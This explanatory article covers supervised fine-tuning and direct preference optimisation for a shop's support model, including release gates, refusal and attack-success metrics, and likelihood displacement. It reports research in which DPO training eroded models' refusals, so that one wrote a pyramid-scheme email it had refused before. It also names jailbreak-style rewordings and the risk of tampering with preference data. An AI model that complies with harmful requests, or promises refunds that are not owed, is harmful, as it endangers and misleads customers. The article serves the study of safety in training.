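# Supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation: risks in the preference data and gaps in the safety tests

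## What a preference-tuning pipeline is

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison contains a question and two answers, one of which a person or a program has marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. This stage normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Since 2023, many developers have used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the preference stage. DPO trains the model on the comparisons with a single loss (the quantity that training reduces) and needs no separate scoring model. The pipeline covers both training stages, as well as collecting the data, testing the new model and deciding whether to deploy it. Software can do most of this work without a person checking each step.

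Suppose an online kitchen equipment shop wants a model to answer its customers' messages. Building one from scratch would cost far too much, so the shop downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (weights) for others to run and modify. The developer made it by pretraining, which means feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation answers a question.

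The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of *The RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned one answers Paris. A customer who asked the shop's base model about a late parcel might get back more complaints about parcels instead of an answer. Many open-weight models also come in a version that the developer has already taken through SFT, preference tuning and some safety training. The shop may well start from one of these, in which case its own training would be added to the developer's.

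### Example answers and preference pairs

An SFT dataset is a file of conversations. Each record usually has a system message, which contains standing instructions that the customer never sees, followed by a user message and an assistant message. Marker tokens separate the messages in a fixed layout called the chat template, which the shop must also use when it deploys the model. In one of the shop's records, the system message sets out the returns policy, the user message asks whether a cast-iron pan can go in the dishwasher, and the assistant message is the reply an experienced support agent wrote.

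The model then trains on next-word prediction, as in pretraining, except that engineers mask the prompt so that only the answer's words count towards the loss. The model learns whatever the answers contain, including sign-offs and mistakes. According to the RLHF Book, about a million prompts can prepare a general-purpose model for the later stages, while a small, focused set can work well in a narrow domain. The shop might start with five thousand old tickets.

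A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Here is a pair from the shop, whose policy allows refunds for 30 days and replacement of faulty goods for two years.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I bought a stand mixer 40 days ago and the bowl has cracked. Can I have my money back? |
| Chosen | I'm sorry about the bowl. The 30-day refund period has passed, but a crack counts as a fault, so we will replace the bowl free of charge. Please send your order number and a photo. |
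| Rejected | I'm so sorry to hear that! As a valued customer you qualify for a full refund, and the money will reach your account tomorrow. |

Both answers are fluent and polite. The rejected one promises money that the shop does not owe, though a customer comparing the two might well have preferred it.

Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the answer labelled "chosen" is often only better than the alternative, not correct. If both answers had falsely promised the refund, one politely and one rudely, the polite one would have been labelled "chosen".

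The shop wants both kinds of data because nothing in a file of good answers marks a false promise as something to avoid. According to The RLHF Book, SFT adjusts the model word by word towards a specific response, whereas preference training works on whole responses and supplies negative feedback as well. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the support staff can get through far more comparisons than written answers in an afternoon. The shop still needs SFT, because without it the staff might be choosing between two rambling continuations of the customer's message.

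Lambert advises comparing answers from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in how they phrase things. The shop therefore generates two answers from its own SFT model for each of several thousand real questions and asks its staff to choose the better one. Raters often use a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain win for one side. Some pairs don't need a rater. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer generates one answer with that constraint in the prompt and another without it, then uses the first as the chosen answer. The shop could do the same with an instruction to ask for the order number.

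Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, as a small one. Many teams new to the work use feedback from AI systems instead of people, but large developers still use human workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company uses crowd workers for.

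### Reward models and judge models

When there are more answers than staff can read, a team needs a program to rate them. One option is a reward model, which is trained to score answers as a human rater would. Engineers usually start from the SFT model, modify it to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number, then train it on preference pairs until the chosen answer tends to get the higher number. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. DPO omits that step, but a team using DPO may still use an existing reward model to rank candidate answers and build its preference pairs from the ranking.

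The other option is a judge model, a language model that rates or compares answers, usually by following written instructions. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, describes judges that pick the better of two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade it against an expert's reference answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for a refund request in which a judge model checks that the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. In the same test, ordinary code checks that the system processed the refund, because an assistant can announce a refund that never took place.

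A judge model costs less than a human grader and can assess free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic recommends calibrating it against human graders. Developers use judge models both to label training data and to grade tests. If they use the same judge for both, its errors can enter the model through the labels and go unnoticed in the tests.

### Continuous integration, and where a model departs from it

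The shop's website team already has a routine for making changes safely, and it is natural to use the same routine for the model. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of running automated tests on every software change before accepting it. *Continuous Integration* (2024), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, gives a fuller definition, in which everyone on a team also merges their work into the shared code at least once a day so that they find conflicts early.

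Suppose a developer changes how the site calculates postage. She copies the current code, makes the change, writes tests for it and runs the whole test set on her own machine. She then brings in any changes her colleagues have merged in the meantime, runs the tests again and submits her work. A separate machine rebuilds the site and repeats the tests. If a single test fails, the build fails or, in the article's words, "99.9% green is still red". DORA's *Continuous integration*, guidance from a Google Cloud research programme on software delivery, recommends tests that finish within about ten minutes and are reliable enough for a failure to mean a real problem.

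A language model has trouble meeting that last condition. It computes probabilities for the next word, and the software around it usually uses them to draw a word at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Engineers therefore run each prompt several times and have to decide how many successes are enough. In Anthropic's worked example, an assistant that succeeds at a task three times in four has only about a 42% chance of succeeding on three runs in a row.

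One failed prompt need not mean a fault, either. In *CASPER*, which proposes a method for deciding which tests to rerun first, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) explain that a new version can be more accurate overall and still get wrong some cases that the old version got right. An average over the whole test set conceals which behaviour has got worse, so they group related prompts and look for a drop within a group. For the shop, one bad reply about a delivery date is weak evidence of a fault, but a drop across forty delivery questions is worth a morning of an engineer's time.

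Another difference matters more for safety. The developer who changed the postage calculation can work out which parts of the site depend on the function she edited. Engineers can't do the same after training a model, because training adjusts weights used in every answer. Three hundred new pairs about refunds might alter the tone of the model's cooking advice, or its reply to a customer who asks for something dangerous, so the engineers have to retest behaviour they never meant to change.

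### Regression suites, release gates and safety rates

Engineers keep a regression suite, a set of test prompts that they rerun after each change to detect behaviour that has become worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling it with core tasks and past failures, and running it whenever the model version, prompt templates or underlying documents change significantly. Engineers accept differences in wording and look for problems such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* sets out a routine in which the team responsible for an incident in live service writes a test for it, and the test stays in the suite. For example, if the shop's assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, every later run includes the stranger's request.

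A release gate is a test with a pass threshold that a new model must meet before deployment. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant, with five measures that include a task success rate of at least 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. A version that meets every threshold proceeds, one that narrowly misses a threshold is held for engineers to examine, and one that falls below 70% of any target is sent back. Unlike the postage code, where a single failure stops everything, this gate can let a version proceed even if it fails one safety test in twenty.

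Thresholds can also be relative to earlier versions. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) lets a new model lose at most five percentage points on the tests of any previous release and at most two on a frozen set of general tasks. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) applies gating to support tickets and compares each candidate with the latest baseline. Its developers also test the gate by running it on deliberately damaged versions, such as one without its main safety constraints.

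The safety part of a gate commonly relies on two numbers. The first is the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The model should refuse a customer who asks the shop how to defeat the lid lock on a pressure cooker, but answer one who asks how to let the steam out safely. A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate and be useless, so *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports refusals of harmless requests as a separate figure, which should be low.

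The attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. An adversarial request is worded to get round the model's training. For example, the customer might claim to be a repair engineer or ask for a story in which a character forces the lid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a judge model or a simple search for certain words, so different judges can produce different rates for the same model.

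The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests may answer some of the other 10% safely. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) makes this point, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) labels safe compliance separately from refusal and unsafe compliance. For example, if asked about the lid lock, the shop's model might give general advice on cleaning the rubber seal, which is not a refusal but would not help someone force the lid.

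How far the shop can trust the resulting model depends on what the preference data can introduce and what the safety tests can show. A preference pair records which answer won but not why, so training can pick up any feature that the winning answers share, whether or not the raters cared about it. If staff tend to choose the warmer reply, the model may become warm and less accurate. If another model wrote or labelled the pairs, the trained model may also pick up that model's habits. Anyone able to edit the file may be able to shape the model's behaviour too. A pass on the safety tests means that the model behaved acceptably on the prompts included, in those runs, by the standard of the person or system that judged it. Customers will send other messages, and the shop has to decide how much it can infer from a pass about how the model will handle them.

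## How direct preference optimisation works, and how it can make chosen answers less likely, 2023 to 2024

Once the kitchen shop has an SFT model and a file of preference pairs, it needs a way to update the model's weights using the pairs. Before 2023 this usually meant training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a single loss that has the same optimum and requires neither step. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, and by 2024 several groups had noticed that training could make the chosen answers less likely. In one set of experiments, models trained only to refuse harmful requests refused far fewer of them after training.

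### The method that DPO replaced

In the older method, the language model answers many prompts, and the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those in its training data. If the shop's staff had tended to prefer replies with an apology, reinforcement learning might produce a model that apologises in every sentence. To limit this, engineers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference model and subtract a penalty when the new model drifts away from it. Training then tries to maximise

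average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers that the new model itself generates. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Beta (β) sets the price of drifting. The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied, since without it training could settle on a handful of high-scoring replies.

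The procedure takes a lot of computation, because engineers have to run several models at once and generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues also describe it as complex and often unstable.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the same penalised objective and works out which model would maximise it. For a given reward function, the best possible model π₁ is

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

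Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π₁, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₁). Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π₁.

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one answer has a reward 0.2 higher than another, then with a beta of 0.1, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. With a beta of 0.5, the factor is only about 1.5, so the model stays closer to the reference.

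This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10²³⁵ possible answers of just fifty tokens. But it is possible to turn the formula round and express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimisation also uses the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of choice, which reward models already used. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, raters prefer each answer half the time, and if answer 1 scores 1.2 higher, they prefer it about 77% of the time.

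Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. The last step is to put the model in training in place of the unknown best model, and to choose the weights under which the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one pair, this means minimising

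loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

and training averages this loss over all the pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the resulting language model as "secretly a reward model", because β times the log-ratio acts as its score for an answer. Dropping Z(x) loses nothing in theory, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best model. The equivalence with the older method concerns only the optimum, though, and a real dataset contains just two of those 10²³⁵ possible answers for each prompt.

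### The gradient, beta and the starting point

The DPO gradient, which gives the direction in which each training step moves the model's weights, has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. Both are scaled by the same factor, β × σ(−margin). The σ(−margin) term is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.23 at a margin of 1.2, and 0.77 at a margin of −1.2, where the model ranks the rejected answer higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

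DPO has no separate penalty for drift, so beta limits it through the margin. To reach a margin of 1.2 with a beta of 0.1, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities must widen by 12. With a beta of 0.5 it must widen by only 2.4, and with 0.01 by 120. A pair's weight in training shrinks as its margin grows, so with a higher beta, training slows after a smaller change. Meta used a beta of 0.1 for Llama 3, according to its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One value may not suit every pair, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes setting beta separately for each pair according to how reliable the preference is.

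SFT comes first partly because the DPO loss measures every change from the reference model, so that model should already give reasonable answers. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both answers in each pair. If a team has pairs from elsewhere and no matching SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports earlier analysis showing that DPO depends strongly on this starting point and tends to lower the probability of the rejected answers before it does much to raise that of the chosen ones.

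In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Meta found that DPO required less computing power than PPO for its large models and did better on instruction-following tests.

### One pair in numbers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny, and engineers work with its logarithm. In the pair about the cracked mixer bowl, the chosen answer offers a replacement and the rejected one promises a refund. Suppose both answers start at a log-probability of −40 and beta is 0.1.

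| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer gains | −38 | −50 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Both answers lose | −42 | −60 | 1.8 | 0.153 |

In the second row, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 10, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.263. The offer of a replacement is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, as the shop wanted.

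In the third row, the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 20. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 20) = 1.8 and the loss is 0.153, which is lower than in the second row. Yet the chosen answer is only about 0.14 times as likely as it was before training. An engineer who watched only the loss would pick this model over the one in the second row.

This is called likelihood displacement, where chosen answers become less likely even though the loss improves. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when both answers in the pair become less likely, others become more likely. The pair contains no information about which ones. They might be other polite offers to replace the bowl, and nobody at the shop would notice the change, or they might be replies telling the customer that nothing can be done.

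*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The preference pair favours B over A, and C never appears in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that training reduces the model's raw scores for A and B to 0.05 and 0.10 but leaves C at 0.3. After the scores are rescaled to sum to one, B has fallen to 0.22 and C has risen to 0.67, so the model now prefers B to A but usually answers C.

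### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and studied which answers gain the probability that the chosen answer loses. They call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier work had attributed it to long answers, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage, so they began with a very simple experiment.

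One set of experiments used prompts that each contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with a single token as the answer. Models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters went through a short round of SFT, then DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over the runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The chosen answer also became less likely in models that had skipped SFT.

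The detailed results are a little less alarming than the headline example because the reversal in OLMo-1B was temporary. The model shifted towards "Yes" within the first five training steps, but by step 25 the tokens that had gained most were variants of "no", with a leading space or in lower case. A developer who stopped training early would have got a model that favoured the opposite answer to the one intended.

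Razin and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a network represents words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network compares with its representation of the text so far to calculate how likely the token is. A DPO step moves the representation of the text in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and subtraction removes what they share, presumably including much of what makes the words negative. The difference may point towards something irrelevant, or towards "Yes".

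For longer answers they derived a score that measures how similar the two answers in a pair are to the model in question. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, and define it as

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the network's internal vectors at each position in the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻, which is large when both are long and point the same way. The second term is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means the two answers are more similar. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

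To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two public datasets, trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and measured how the log-probability of the chosen answers changed. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the chosen answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained some in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure earlier authors had suggested, did not predict the losses, so a pair can be risky even when its answers are worded differently.

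### Training refusals away

The same group then studied safety training. They used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and if both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. They trained each model on 85% of its pairs, with a beta of 0.1, and kept the rest for testing.

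DPO training intended only to make the models refuse instead lowered their refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Llama had originally refused, twice, to write an email persuading retired women to join a healthcare pyramid scheme. Both refusals went into the training data, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

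In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The shop could easily produce such pairs too, because its starting model has already had some safety training. If asked how to defeat the lid lock on a pressure cooker, the model might answer once with "I can't help you get round the lid lock" and once with "I'm sorry, but I can't explain how to bypass that lock". Suppose the reward model scores the first higher, although the difference between them has nothing to do with safety. Training then has to make the second less likely, but the two are so similar that this also makes the first less likely. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the obvious alternative to refusing is to explain how to defeat the lock.

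Further runs support this account. Refusal rates dropped when the researchers trained the models only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained them only on pairs of non-refusals. Breaking ties at random made little difference, as did switching to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method with a different loss.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The same judge model labelled the pairs and measured the refusals, and the researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower rate might have done less damage. But errors by the judge seem unlikely to explain a fall of 41 percentage points, and the published transcripts show models complying with requests they had previously refused.

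Razin and colleagues proposed removing pairs with similar answers. They scored the pairs using a version of CHES adjusted for answer length and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. Training on these raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more were kept the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which also trained the model to imitate the chosen refusals, prevented the drop too but raised refusals by less.

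The log-probabilities from these runs don't quite match the refusal rates. With the SFT term, the log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by an average of 20.2 for Gemma and 28.6 for Llama. With the filtered data it fell by 45.7 and 27.7, yet those models refused more. Most likely the probability went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is a reason to check a model's behaviour, but it can't show by itself whether the model has become less safe.

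Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO generally weakens refusals, and it doesn't always. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-32B refused sensitive cultural questions more often after SFT than the base model did, and more often still after DPO. Safety can also decline for other reasons, such as training on preference pairs written by a stronger model, or ordinary SFT.

### Why the loss allows it

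Later work has mostly confirmed that DPO can make chosen answers less likely, and has added to the explanation. Part of the problem is in the loss itself. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero can reduce the loss as far as one likes, even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the chosen answer's probability doesn't also approach zero. The same drop in probability also widens the margin more when the rejected answer is already rare. Cutting its probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 widens the margin as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, although the second cut removes a hundred times as much probability.

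Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to how DPO is derived. The penalty in the original objective covers every possible answer. They prove that the same DPO loss results if the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to the reference on other answers. They also show that the best models under this narrower penalty give every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. This result requires some answer outside the dataset to have at least as high a reward as those in it, which is very likely with two answers per prompt. PPO, by contrast, applies the penalty to new answers that the model generates throughout training.

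*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another argument, according to which the fall is inevitable. This is true if the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model produces, because their average log-ratio is then the negative of a KL divergence. That can't be above zero, so any change to the model makes them less likely on average. But the argument doesn't extend to all pairs. Razin and colleagues also trained on refusals and non-refusals that a range of other models had written and human raters had labelled, and the chosen answers gained probability.

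Where the lost probability goes depends on the network. It tends to collect on the answer that was already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this effect in Pythia-410M, a small model they trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Chosen answers lost 11.9 in log-probability, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. Rejected answers lost 26.35, while the model's most likely output gained 5.85.

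An update for one pair also changes the probability of answers with a similar meaning elsewhere in the dataset, according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). If the shop's staff rejected a long apology in one conversation and chose one in another, the two updates may partly undo each other.

### Changes to the loss

The simplest fix is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which Razin and colleagues compared with their filter. Researchers often call this a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term and the combined loss DPO+NLL. Meta used one with a weight of 0.2 in Llama 3, partly to stop the chosen answers' log-probability from falling. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss because they appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so training would otherwise push the same token to be more and less likely at once.

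The weight on the extra SFT term is hard to choose. DPO's push on the chosen answer cannot exceed beta and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term's push stays constant. Cho and colleagues calculate that with a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong as the DPO term. In a simplified example, they found that weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix the original problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from the reference.

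DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the third row of the shop's table, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 2. With a penalty strength of 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.0, which reduces the margin from 1.8 to 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.371. But if training lowers the rejected answer's log-probability from −60 to −100, the margin rises to 4.8 and the loss falls to 0.008, with the chosen answer still at −42. Cho and colleagues also object, in general terms, that making the rejected answer less likely can offset the penalty.

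Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much making the rejected answer less likely can reduce the loss. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the new model's and the reference model's probabilities. If each contributes half, the mixture can't fall below half of the reference probability, however low the new model's probability gets. In the third row, this would give a margin of about −0.13 and a loss of 0.76, higher than before training, so the loss no longer favours that outcome. If the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer will keep at least half of its original probability.

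Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one whose minimum is in a different place. Their loss, SquaredPO, behaves like DPO with a beta that rises for any answer whose probability has fallen. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with each method, and report that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO pushes down the probability of a rejected answer less strongly once that answer has become very unlikely.

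### How well the repairs hold up

Whether a repair appears to work depends on the measure. Mouiche and Bahi measured the change in the chosen answers' log-probability in tests on Pythia-410M. Extra SFT before DPO did not help, as the log-probability fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 without it. DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term on a fixed schedule, hardly helped either. IPO reduced the drop to about 1. Cal-DPO, which pulls the model's implicit rewards towards fixed targets, produced a gain of 1.0, and Gate-DPO produced gains of 1.2 to 1.3. The gated models had smaller margins than plain DPO, about 8.5 to 8.9 against 14.5, but did much less damage to unrelated answers. These runs went through the data five or six times, which may have made the displacement worse than in a typical single pass.

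Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured answer quality instead. They trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a strong baseline model's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
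|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

All the earlier repairs did worse than plain DPO. Cal-DPO, which had reversed the fall in the chosen answers' probability on the small model, scored barely above the SFT starting point on the length-controlled measure and below it on the other. The two studies used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that protecting the chosen answers' probability and improving the answers are separate goals. This fits with Razin and colleagues' statement in 2024 that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following.

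The comparison is weaker evidence about safety, because AlpacaEval 2 measures general helpfulness and Pang and colleagues kept 50% or 90% of the pairs. Razin and colleagues found that the filter protected refusals only when they kept 15% or less. Computing the filter's scores for about 60,000 pairs took around 50 minutes on eight high-end processors, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which runs DPO on pairs whose two answers have clearly different quality ratings, then SFT on the chosen answers from the close pairs. It had the best score by a clear margin. However, when they deliberately put a tenth of the pairs in the wrong group, its length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%, slightly below plain DPO's. The shop's ratings would probably contain errors too, so the shop shouldn't count on the full gain.

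*MCP Safety Training* (2025) offers a more direct comparison for refusals. The researchers used ten versions of the DPO loss to train Llama-3.2-1B to refuse attacks that target models using external tools. The standard version did best, with a refusal rate of 23.9% on their strictest measure, about twice the average of the others. This is still a poor result, and it covers only one small model and one kind of attack, but it does not support the idea that a newer loss will be safer by default.

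Researchers have not settled on a standard repair. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods. It suggests using ambiguous pairs only as a rough guide to the direction of improvement, instead of applying a DPO-style loss to them. Some developers address displacement when they select data. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers a set of small models that extract text from documents, filters out pairs likely to cause unwanted shifts in probability. When both answers are poor, it favours pairs with a large difference in score.

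Training software can report how often a model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, relative to the reference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this accuracy can't establish that the model's own answers have improved. In the shop's table, the accuracy would be perfect in both the second and third rows. The engineers can record the chosen answers' log-probabilities during training with almost no extra computation, and a steep fall would be a reason to look more closely. To find out whether the model still refuses to explain the lid lock, they have to ask it several times, in different words.

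## How the two stages were packaged and automated, 2023 to 2026

An engineer can write the DPO loss in a few lines of code. Most of the work in a real run is choosing the data, starting the right job from the right model and deciding whether the result is good enough to use. Between 2023 and 2026, cloud companies and open-model developers packaged this work so that a script could do nearly all of it. Choices that an engineer used to make for each model became default settings, thresholds and instructions to a judge model.

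### Hosted services and open recipes

The kitchen shop could buy the training as a service. It would upload a file of preference pairs, choose a model and start a job, and the provider would train and run the model on its own computers. OpenAI and Microsoft have both sold DPO this way, with almost identical file formats. Each line contains a conversation, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer. Under OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization*, the two answers must be alternative versions of the last assistant message in the conversation. The shop could therefore compare two replies to the customer with the cracked bowl, but not two long conversations that turned out differently because of the assistant's first question.

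OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) contains a complete DPO example for an invented company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants its support assistant to sound more enthusiastic. The script starts with ten customer questions and uses GPT-4.1 mini to expand them to 500. The same model then answers every question twice, once instructed to be an "outrageously friendly" agent for the preferred answer and once to be terse and without empathy for the rejected one. No person reads or labels the pairs. OpenAI presents this dataset as an illustration and suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for real use.

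In *DPO Fine-Tuning Using Microsoft Foundry SDK*, Microsoft (2026) gives a shorter example for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The script uploads a training file and a validation file, waits for the service to process them, then starts the job. Microsoft doesn't suggest how many preference pairs to use.

The shop could instead follow an open recipe on its own or rented computers. Some of the most fully documented recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes data and code as well as model weights. Its Tülu 3 recipe (2024, lead author Nathan Lambert) uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a sum. Ai2 adapted the recipe for its OLMo 2 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same three stages in both the Instruct models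 and the Think models of the next generation. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Ai2 also tried reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour, reused the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning. That left an SFT stage with 2.1 million examples and a DPO stage with 150,000 pairs. Some of the sources were:

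| Source of data | SFT examples | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations with a chatbot) | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | None |
| Python algorithms | 186,345 | 24,096 |
| Following precise instructions | 136,833 | 35,057 |
| Science questions | 99,268 | 26,134 |
| Synthetic multi-turn conversations | None | 10,000 |

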